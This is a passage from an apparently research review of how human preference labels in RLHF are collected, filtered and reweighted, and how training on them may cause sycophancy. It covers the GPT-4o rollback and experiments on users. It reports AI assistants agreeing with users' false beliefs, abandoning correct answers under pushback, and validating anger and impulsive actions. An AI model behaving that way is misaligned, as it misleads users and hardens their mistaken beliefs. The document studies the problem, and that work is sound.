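Ghafouri and colleagues audited PRISM, in which people score chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful prompts are. Both datasets use scales of about 100 points. The researchers used software that compares meanings to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points, which is about one standard deviation of such differences. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. A robustness check on a much larger pool of PRISM pairs gave 54.9%, so the estimate depends heavily on which pairs are included.

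Some of these differences are reasonable. In just over half of the 136 PRISM pairs, the two replies differed, so one may have deserved a higher score. The PluriHarms ratings cover only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt is more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt is about how a school records grades, and its partner is about what personal details the school keeps on its pupils. The paper's classification implies that about 106 of the 240 large differences ran in the direction the researchers expected.

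The stricter count is more convincing. It includes only pairs in which a rater scored equivalent prompts more than 30 points apart or scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. In PluriHarms, 78 of the 673 pairs (11.6%) met either criterion. One rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to a reworded version of the same request.

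PRISM also contains 44 cases in which someone scored the same reply to the same prompt twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these by likely cause:

| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference made up on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
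| Confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers inferred these causes from the content. If they could not imagine why anyone would care about a reply, they concluded that the rater had no preference. That inference is plausible for greetings and thanks, which account for 18 of the 25 cases in the first row. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and the researchers put none of those in the first row. These repeats therefore give little reason to think that raters have no view on contested questions such as the minimum wage.

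### Dropping the inconsistent raters

To study the effect of filtering, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance in random sets of the rater's scores

A value near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The more consistent raters, those below the median on this measure, judged prompts to be 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than raters above it. Filtering out the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. An appendix compares simulated panels of five raters. Panels drawn from the more consistent half reversed the verdict of panels drawn from all raters on 17 prompts, and panels drawn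 from the other half reversed it on 11. The appendix doesn't explain how these counts yield 18.6%.

The paper takes the 13-point gap as evidence that unreliable raters are too permissive, but its measure of inconsistency can also count careful judgment as unreliability. Suppose two raters score five prompts about cruelty to animals, ranging from mild to graphic. The first gives 90, 95, 95, 95 and 100. The second gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 95. If random sets of each rater's scores have a variance of 900, the first rater's inconsistency is 0.01 and the second's is 0.80. The second rater may have noticed that the prompts differ. A developer who kept only raters like the first would get harsher labels, but would not know whether they were more accurate.

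The results show that a filter meant to remove noise can change the values in a dataset, and that a developer can't predict from a rater's background who will be inconsistent. In a model of 97 PluriHarms raters, political views, race, age, education, income and religion explained almost none of the inconsistency. Differences between themes accounted for about half of the variance that remained, and differences between raters for about a ninth. So this filter is unlikely to remove mainly one political camp, although it does remove more of the permissive raters. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether the filter improves a reward model, which they call an open question.

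### Why a committed partisan passes

Checking raters for consistency is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5–8% of the items twice, which adds $250 to a $5,000 budget in their example. A developer can then discard the least consistent raters, or reweight them by multiplying each one's contribution to the training objective by a reliability score.

The choice formula shows how this affects motivated labels. A rater who picks A with probability p, independently each time, gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². In the minimum wage example, a pull of 1.2 toward the confident no (A) raised the hopeful rater's log-odds of picking A over the mixed evidence (B) from −0.6 to 0.6. A committed partisan might have a pull of 4.

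| | Pull toward A | Chance of picking A | Same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater with no settled view | none | 50% | 50% |
| Disinterested rater | 0 | 35% | 54% |
| Hopeful rater | 1.2 | 65% | 54% |
| Committed partisan | 4 | 97% | 94% |

Hope changes which answer the rater favors but leaves their consistency at 54%. The partisan is the most consistent of the four, so a developer who weights labels by consistency would give the partisan's labels the most weight. Tests that reword the question or ask about related policies have the same weakness. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency alone doesn't make a label valid.

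### Choices that raters do not recognize

Asking raters to explain a label may not reveal much about it if they can't remember what they chose. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* with 50 online participants, who each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After some choices, a new page asked them to justify the response they had selected. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the response they had rejected. Participants failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none.

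In one case, a participant picked a response that explained why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised this second response as specific and accurate.

The 91% probably overstates how often people were fooled. A swap counted as detected only if the participant wrote that the response was not the one they had picked. Some justifications matched the original choice even though the participant reported no swap, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation. The page also showed only one response, so participants could not compare the two. Still, a developer who collected these justifications would have attached many of them to the wrong response.

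People may be harder to fool about things they care about. Wu cites earlier work in which people noticed between a third and a half of swaps involving their own moral attitudes. A supporter of the minimum wage would probably notice if their answer on whether the rise reduced employment had been switched to a confident yes. Noticing would show that the rater had a firm opinion, but not whether it came from evidence, values or hope.

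Wu also measured how much wrong labels harm reward models. He swapped the chosen and rejected responses in part of a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, then trained reward models of two sizes. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved at about 16% wrong labels in the smaller model and about 33% in the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher, hardly changed at first, falling by less than one percentage point in the smaller model when 10% of labels were swapped.

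The choice formula helps explain the difference. If 75% of raters prefer B to A, the formula puts B ahead by 1.1. If one label in six is then swapped at random, 67% of the labels favor B and its lead falls to 0.7. B still wins, so accuracy doesn't change. Random swaps would have to affect more than half the labels to reverse the ranking, but a much smaller share of motivated labels can reverse it because they all favor the same answer.

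In another test, closer to that situation, Wu swapped every label in the 30% of pairs with the lowest score gaps, leaving no correct labels in that group to outweigh the wrong ones. This nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the 30% with the highest gaps left it largely intact. If Kunda's account is right, motivated labels should also cluster on close calls, so a developer who monitors only overall accuracy could easily miss them.

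### Bias that raters share

Checks that compare raters with one another also miss any bias the raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could produce such a bias. Raters who spend weeks reading distressing material might all reward different responses than they would when calm. Suppose calm raters pick a comforting reply over a more accurate one 40% of the time, and distressed raters pick it 70% of the time. If half the labels come from each group, the comforting reply wins 55% of comparisons, and collecting more labels makes that figure more precise without removing the bias.

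Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to test this hypothesis but present no data. They note that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labeling, with much less from preference ranking. A direct test would require records that developers rarely publish, such as what each rater had read beforehand and how long they had been working.

### Letting raters reject their own labels

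Raters can also review their own work. For *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label, 1,933 in all. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who wrote it. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

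In one item, annotators read that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each and had to decide whether this implied that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator said that it did and another said that it contradicted the claim, but both later rejected their own explanations. The two who had said that the sentence leaves the maximum price open stood by theirs.

Annotators accepted 89% of their own explanations, but 188 of the 500 items had at least one label that counted as an error. The remaining labels still varied, averaging 1.5 different labels per item. In this sense the method separates error from legitimate variation without anyone having to overrule a rater. It suits honest mistakes especially well, since a rater who misread a response can say so.

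It is less likely to catch the hopeful rater, who thought that A had better support and may well still think so a month later. Reading other people's explanations might help, especially if one cites a study the rater had ignored. The method also lets a majority of the other annotators reject an explanation. They rejected more explanations than the writers did, although in the newspaper example two of them accepted the explanation for "contradicts" that its writer had rejected. On the minimum wage, a panel of opponents might reject a supporter's reasons because they dislike the supporter's values.

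The experiment used a small group of trained annotators and only items chosen because people disagree about them, so the share of errors may be quite different in ordinary preference data. The second round also took each annotator about 15 hours, on top of 26 for the first.

### How much disagreement is error

Perspectivists cite an estimate that pure annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of disagreements in preference data. The estimate goes back to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), in which Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where several people had judged each pair of responses. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases with only slight preferences. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and identified ten causes. The most common are below, along with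 errors. A single disagreement can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The last row is narrower than the citation suggests. It covers mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, that some raters missed or considered less serious than others did. It would include a rater who noticed a small mistake and forgave it, but not one who accidentally clicked the wrong button, so it does not measure how often raters made errors. The figures therefore support the view that most disagreement involves style or unclear prompts, but they don't show what share of labels is wrong.

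They also don't show how many labels are motivated, because none of the ten causes concerns what a rater wanted to be true. If raters split between the short, confident A and the longer, hedged B, a researcher would naturally attribute the split to length, which could be right for one rater and wrong for another. Causes can also combine. Xu and Jurgens point out that ambiguous language can lead people from different groups to interpret the same text differently.

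Some developers remove examples that raters disagree on without checking why they disagree. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with the most disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore them for their analysis. Filtering this way would remove many contested political questions, regardless of whether raters disagreed because of their values or their wishes.

### Raters' attitudes and toxicity labels

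Researchers began connecting labels to raters' attitudes before chatbots trained on preferences were common. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Participants also completed questions about their beliefs, including a standard scale of denial of racial inequality and resentment toward racial minorities. People who scored higher on this scale found the anti-Black posts less offensive and less racist (correlations of −0.51 and −0.57). People who thought hate speech does serious harm found the posts more offensive. A second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, found associations in the same direction.

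Conservative raters and those who scored high on the racist beliefs scale were also more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Sap and colleagues then examined Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. Its scores for anti-Black posts matched the ratings of people who scored high on the scale better than those of people who scored low.

This may be the most persuasive case for discarding labels, because few developers would want a moderation system to learn from resentment of the people it is supposed to protect. But the correlations don't show how resentment, factual beliefs and values each contributed to the ratings. One of the posts claims that anti-Black racism is not a big deal. A rater who agrees has a motive to deny that the post is racist, since admitting it would reflect badly on them. The same rater may also sincerely believe racism is rare, or think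 people should tolerate offensive speech. Sap and colleagues asked for personal opinions and did not define racism for raters, so none of these labels was incorrect under the task's instructions.

They recommend recording raters' attitudes along with their labels, which would preserve the labels. A developer who excluded raters by their score on the scale would need to choose a cutoff. The exclusions could also change the political balance of the data, which a reward model can learn.

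### Whose labels the filters remove

Most developers who filter raters look for people who label in unusual ways, rather than asking about attitudes. They assume these people are spammers clicking through the task for money. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three standard filters on two datasets with known spammers. In the first, 123 people judged the safety of chatbot conversations, and 19 were spammers. In the second, 207 online workers answered questions about their working experiences, and 40 were spammers.

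In the survey of workers, no filter classified people more accurately than assuming that nobody was a spammer. In the safety data, two filters did slightly better than this, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of raters. The third, CrowdTruth, which builds on Aroyo and Welty's work on disagreement, soon did worse than removing nobody. It also reduced the variety of opinions the most. Once the filters removed more than about 5% of raters, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine raters.

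The filters failed because they are designed to catch spammers who answer at random. Most real spammers answered much like everyone else, and the ones who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always clicks the most common answer agrees with other people quite often, so a filter based on agreement tends to keep them. It is more likely to remove a sincere person with an unusual opinion. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets but found only these two suitable, so the 5% figure is a rough guide.

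An agreement filter could also treat the two sides of the minimum wage debate very differently. Of the 100 raters in the earlier example, 42 chose the confident no (A), 30 the mixed evidence (B) and 28 the confident yes (C). Those who chose A agree with 41% of the other raters, compared with 29% for B and 27% for C. Filtering out the 28 raters with the lowest agreement would remove everyone who chose C and raise A's share from 42% to 58%, even though the A and C labels were both produced by hope. Removing only 5% of raters would limit the increase to about two percentage points, but it would leave at least 65 of the 70 hopeful labels in the data.

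## Do uncorrected labels teach models to validate users' beliefs?

The main worry about training on the hopeful labels that filters leave in the data is sycophancy. After 2023, preference labels became the usual explanation for sycophancy. Research from 2026 partly supports that explanation, but also suggests that much of the behavior exists before a model learns from any preference label.

### The case against preference labels in 2023

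*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. When a user doubted a correct answer, one of the assistants, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. All five were trained with human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the labels.

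They took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful response. A language model compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a regression:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if A has the feature and B doesn't, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 if they are equal on it. Each α measures how much that feature matters to raters. This is the standard choice formula, with the difference between the two responses' scores split up by feature. The formula predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a response more likely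 to be chosen.

No feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. A change from 50% to 56% raises the log-odds by 0.24, not much more than the 0.18 implied by Thaler's experiment on trust in news. The regression also can't show why raters favored agreeing responses. They may have shared the user's belief, wanted to be kind, or found those responses more convincing.

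A second experiment suggests that some of the bias toward agreement does not come from wishful thinking. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and asked crowdworkers to choose between a response that corrected the user and a persuasive one that agreed. The workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, and they could not look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. On the hardest ones, the reward model for Claude 2 preferred the agreeing response 45% of the time. The workers' wrong choices look like honest mistakes, so removing every motivated label would still leave them in the data.

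Using that reward model to choose the highest-scoring of several responses reduced two kinds of sycophancy, but using it for reinforcement learning increased some kinds. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and Sharma and colleagues concluded only that human preferences were part of the cause.

### How training magnifies a small tilt

A lean of six points may seem too small to matter. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how it can grow. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. In the ideal case, training that maximizes reward while penalizing drift changes the probability of each response y from π₀(y) to

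π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(t·r(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number t measures how hard training pushes toward high scores, and a weaker penalty on drift means a larger t. It follows that the rate of agreement changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of responses that agreed before training, m₁ is the average of e^(t·r) among agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average among corrections. Agreement therefore rises exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. When t is small, this simply means that agreeing responses have the higher average reward.

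Suppose a user wrongly says that the minimum wage rise eliminated no jobs. Before training, the model agrees 40% of the time. If 56% of raters prefer an agreeing response to a correction, agreeing responses score 0.24 higher. The table shows how often the model would agree after training, both in this case and if 56% of raters preferred the correction.

| Training pressure (t) | 56% of raters prefer agreement | 44% of raters prefer agreement |
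|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 46% | 34% |
| 5 | 69% | 17% |
| 10 | 88% | 6% |

Raters are almost evenly split, but under strong training pressure the model nearly always gives the answer that the slight majority prefers, because training favors high-scoring answers rather than reproducing the raters' split. The effect is smaller if the model rarely agreed with users before training. A model that started at 1% agreement would reach only 3% at a pressure of 5.

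Average scores can be misleading under strong pressure. Suppose that every correction scores 0, nine in ten agreeing responses score −0.5, and the tenth scores 1. Agreeing responses score lower on average, and at a pressure of 1 the model's rate of agreement falls from 40% to 35%. At a pressure of 5, it rises to 91%, because training shifts the model toward the few agreeing responses that score best. A developer who checked only the average scores, or only the early stages of training, would expect sycophancy to fall.

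Shapira and colleagues connect the reward to the labels using pairs in which one response agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters pick the agreeing response, then average these across pairs. If the choice formula fits the raters' choices, agreeing responses have the higher average reward exactly when this average is positive. Raters can therefore pick agreeing responses in most comparisons even though those responses have the lower average reward. For example, if raters pick the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, they pick it in 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are −0.09.

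This bias favors whichever belief the user expresses, so a balanced panel of raters may not remove it. In the earlier 100-rater example, the hopes of supporters and opponents partly canceled out because everyone judged the same three answers to the same question. They would not cancel out if supporters rewarded agreement with prompts that deny job losses and opponents rewarded agreement with prompts that assert them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, since that person is likely to share the mistaken belief in the prompt. They did not test this, but Lambert's advice to have someone else label the responses rests on a similar concern.

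They did test whether the reward predicts if sycophancy rises or falls. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When they had a model produce several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. This matches the theory, but it also means that selecting for reward reduced sycophancy on most prompts.

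### A penalty on agreement

The remedy that Shapira and colleagues propose is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy on a prompt is

λ = max(0, log(m₁/m₀) / t)

In the example where 56% of raters prefer agreement, λ is 0.24, which cancels the reward gap and keeps the model at 40%. This penalty produces the model closest to the one ordinary training would have produced, among all trained models that satisfy this limit. The model should therefore keep most of what it would have learned from the labels about other matters.

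The penalty leaves the raters' labels unchanged, and nobody has to guess why a rater chose an answer. But someone has to decide which of the users' beliefs are false, and the developer needs a way to detect agreement, including implied agreement. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy. The penalty only prevents agreement from increasing, so a model that already agreed with 40% of false beliefs would continue to do so.

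### Which claims raters like to see affirmed

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, but a count of how often raters prefer agreement includes both justified and sycophantic agreement. To separate the two, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge whether each claim by a user was valid, invalid, contested or of some other kind, and place each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test items, the model agreed with most human judges 92% of the time about whether a response was sycophantic.

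They applied this method to HH-RLHF and two other datasets. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between responses from different models. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries choose among four responses. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable than the alternative, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
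|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

If we leave out the ties, raters chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% of the time in the third. That is close to the 56% used in the example above. The lean varies with the kind of claim, however:

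| Gap by type of claim (points) | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters who prefer agreement with a valid factual claim are mostly preferring the right answer. They lean toward agreement less for contested factual claims, which probably include the claim that a minimum wage rise cost no jobs, than for valid claims. The 23.4-point gap in Chatbot Arena for invalid moral and interpersonal claims is worrying. Chatbot Arena users vote on replies to their own messages, so a user who wrongly insists they were right in a quarrel would be judging a reply in which they have an obvious stake.

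This pattern fits the conjecture about people who label responses to their own prompts, but it is weak evidence because the three datasets also differ in their prompts, the models they compare and their instructions to raters. The gap in Chatbot Arena widened from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, while in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9, and the study doesn't establish why. The figures for moral claims also depend on a language model's judgment of which claims are invalid.

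Even justified agreement in the training data could teach a reward model to favor agreeing with users who are wrong. If the model can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones, it may learn from the valid ones that agreeing responses usually win, and apply that pattern to both. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest reweighting the data by type of claim, but they did not train models on these labels to test this.

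They trained a small model with an AI judge in place of human raters. Shapira and colleagues mention feedback from explicit rules or AI models as a way to avoid inheriting raters' biases, but written rules can bring in the same bias. A language model wrote one rubric for "supportiveness" that rewarded responses that validate users' views. Across 20 values, training on rubrics that emphasized the value led to 39.9% inappropriate agreement, compared with 36.9% for rubrics that emphasized its opposite. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and among 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions.

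### Sycophancy at each stage of training

If preference labels were the main source of sycophancy, it should rise sharply when training on them begins. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this in three small models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. Its three tests measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user disputed it, how often it sided with the user's stated opinions, and how often its advice protected the user's self-image. The figures show each model's score before and after preference training.

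| | Gives up correct answers | Sides with opinions | Protects self-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 53.4% → 48.0% | 91.8% → 91.8% | 76.6% → 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 | 60.5% → 63.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 83.9% → 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 | 50.9% → 45.1% | 84.8% → 92.0% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Across all nine, the score rose by only 0.3 points on average. Three of the four increases were in OLMo 3, so the effect seems to depend on how each developer does preference training.

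Much larger changes came earlier, when developers fine-tuned the models on sample instructions and replies. Between the base model and the end of this stage, protection of the user's self-image rose from 41% to 77% in SmolLM3 and by 27 to 31 points in the other two models. OLMo 3 also became 11.7 points more likely to side with users' opinions during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which came after preference training.

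Yang and colleagues then looked for sycophancy in the training data. They identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly different training examples produced it. Sample replies and preference data scored about the same per example, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many sample replies as preference examples. In all three model families, the responses that won preference comparisons scored higher than those that lost. This agrees with the Meta study's finding that preferred responses tend toward agreement, though in these models that tendency added little to the sycophancy learned in earlier stages.

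The study is stronger evidence about preference training than about human labels. AI models wrote many of the sample replies, and those models had been through preference training, so human preferences may have influenced the replies indirectly. Yang and colleagues also chose models with open training data, and Lambert notes that no open model has come with fully open human preference data. The preference stages in the study may therefore have relied heavily on AI judgments, which would reflect human raters' hopes only indirectly.

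Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, help to explain why researchers have disagreed about the origin of sycophancy. They tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions, and read the probability of each answer directly from the model. A model's lead is how far its own answer is ahead of the one the user suggests, in log-odds. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if

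push ≥ lead

Suppose a base model has a lead of 1 and a suggestion pushes it by 1.5, so it switches. After further training, its lead is 4 and the same suggestion pushes it by 2, so it keeps its answer even though the user's opinion moves it more than before. Researchers who counted only switches would report that training had made the model less sycophantic. In most of the models that Yao and colleagues tested, later training did increase the lead several times over.

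They also found that two behaviors with different origins are both called sycophancy. One is deference to a claim made alongside the question, such as "I think the answer is B." Every base model already did this, and moved further toward B when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. The other is giving up an answer when the user objects to it. Base models mostly kept their answers when the user gave no reason for objecting, while released models abandoned more than half of the answers they held least firmly. The second behavior was already present after fine-tuning on sample replies. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3, but it kept growing in OLMo 2.

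One of these results seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, whose base models gave up correct answers more often than the fine-tuned versions did. But Yang and colleagues used a different test, a series of increasingly forceful objections with arguments and citations, which a base model may treat like any other claims in its input. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) counted five ways of measuring sycophancy and warned that results from different methods are hard to compare. The two studies that seem to conflict do agree about preference training, which made Tülu 3 less likely to give in to objections and two generations of OLMo more likely to.

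### Why a small average effect can hide a large one

In theory, preference training can amplify a slight bias toward agreement, yet it hardly changed the average scores in the three open models. Both can be true because training increases agreement where the reward favors it and reduces it elsewhere, so a benchmark that averages over many prompts can show almost no change. The open models may also have trained under little optimization pressure. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to measure the reward gap and the change in behavior for each prompt in the same models.

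Preference labels could also be at fault for failing to remove existing sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues argued in 2023 that reinforcement learning should have removed sycophancy if the reward model had strongly discouraged it. By the formula above, a model that agrees with 80% of false beliefs would fall to 25% at a pressure of 5 if corrections scored 0.5 higher than agreement. If both scored the same, it would stay at 80%.

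If discarding motivated labels leaves raters evenly split between answers that agree with users and answers that correct them, the model keeps whatever sycophancy it learned earlier. Correcting those labels to favor accurate answers would train the model against that sycophancy. Discarding them would have a similar effect only if the remaining raters favored accurate answers.

These studies do not show that human labels are harmless in commercial products. They used small open models whose developers did not have hundreds of millions of users voting on replies. OpenAI did, and in April 2025 it gave those votes a larger role in training.

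### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the updated model's replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

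Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favor agreeable replies.

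The amplification formula shows how such a change could have a sudden effect. Suppose the main signal scores corrections 0.5 higher than agreement, and user ratings score agreement 1 higher than corrections. (OpenAI has not published the real figures.) If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, corrections score 0.2 higher overall, and at a pressure of 5 a model's rate of agreement falls from 40% to 20%. If user ratings make up half the reward and the ratings themselves stay the same, agreement scores 0.25 higher overall, and the same model's rate of agreement rises from 40% to 70%.

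Thumbs ratings are also where we would most expect motivated labels, because the rater usually wrote the prompt, often cares about the answer, and isn't told to judge accuracy. But OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed only this signal, so its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. It also doesn't show how many approving users hoped an answer was true and how many simply liked the tone.

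OpenAI missed the problem before release partly because its checks, like its training, relied on users' approval. Testing for approval is unlikely to reveal a problem caused by training on it. Results from a trial with a small group of users suggested that they liked the model. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response.

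OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested something similar to memory in 14 models by placing a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. This happened without any change to the training data, so a developer with perfectly clean labels would still need to check how the assistant uses information about its users.

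### What agreement does to users

An agreeable assistant can strengthen a user's belief even when the user has no desire for it to be true. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a user who reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the assistant picks its examples without regard to what the user thinks. Suppose this user has seen the numbers 2-4-6 and is undecided between two rules, "even numbers that go up by two" and "any even numbers." The assistant offers 8-10-12 because it fits the first rule, which the user has mentioned. If the user considers this example ten times as likely under the first rule as under the second, their confidence in the first rises from 50% to 91%, and a second such example raises it to 99%. But the assistant chose both examples to fit the user's guess, so they aren't evidence of which rule is right.

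Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, who tried to discover the rule in three rounds with a chatbot. The true rule was that all three numbers are even. Some participants used GPT-5.1 with no special instructions about which examples to give. For others, the chatbot gave examples that confirmed their guess, examples that contradicted it, or random examples from a fixed list.

| Chatbot's examples | Discovered the rule | Change in confidence (points, 0–100 scale) |
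|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1's own choice | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen to break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot became slightly more confident, and very few of them found the rule. Those who saw random examples found it five times as often. But the difference in how often people found the rule with confirming and rule-breaking examples could have been due to chance, and more people dropped out of the random group than out of the others. The puzzle also had no personal or political importance. GPT-5.1 may have offered confirming examples because it took the participant's guess as a request to check it, so the experiment doesn't show that preference training caused the effect.

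Batista and Griffiths also summarize studies that are closer to everyday use. Rathje and colleagues found that short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and raised their opinion of their own intelligence. Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a personal conflict with such a chatbot became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. People rated the sycophantic chatbot's responses as higher in quality in one study and considered the chatbot less biased in the other.

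These reactions could affect later labels. If an assistant has repeatedly confirmed a minimum wage supporter's belief that the rise cost no jobs, the supporter may become more confident in that answer and give it a thumbs-up in a later rating task, whether or not they still hope it is true. Their label would then look like an honest mistake, even though an earlier model had helped cause it. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to compare a model trained on the votes of people who had used a sycophantic model with one trained on the votes of people who had not.

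## Training experiments that discard, reweight or preserve labels

Most studies of sycophancy measure the effects of training on unaltered labels. A few experiments adjust the labels before training, then compare the resulting model with one trained on the original labels. The largest improvement comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew which labels were wrong.

### Discounting labels that look biased

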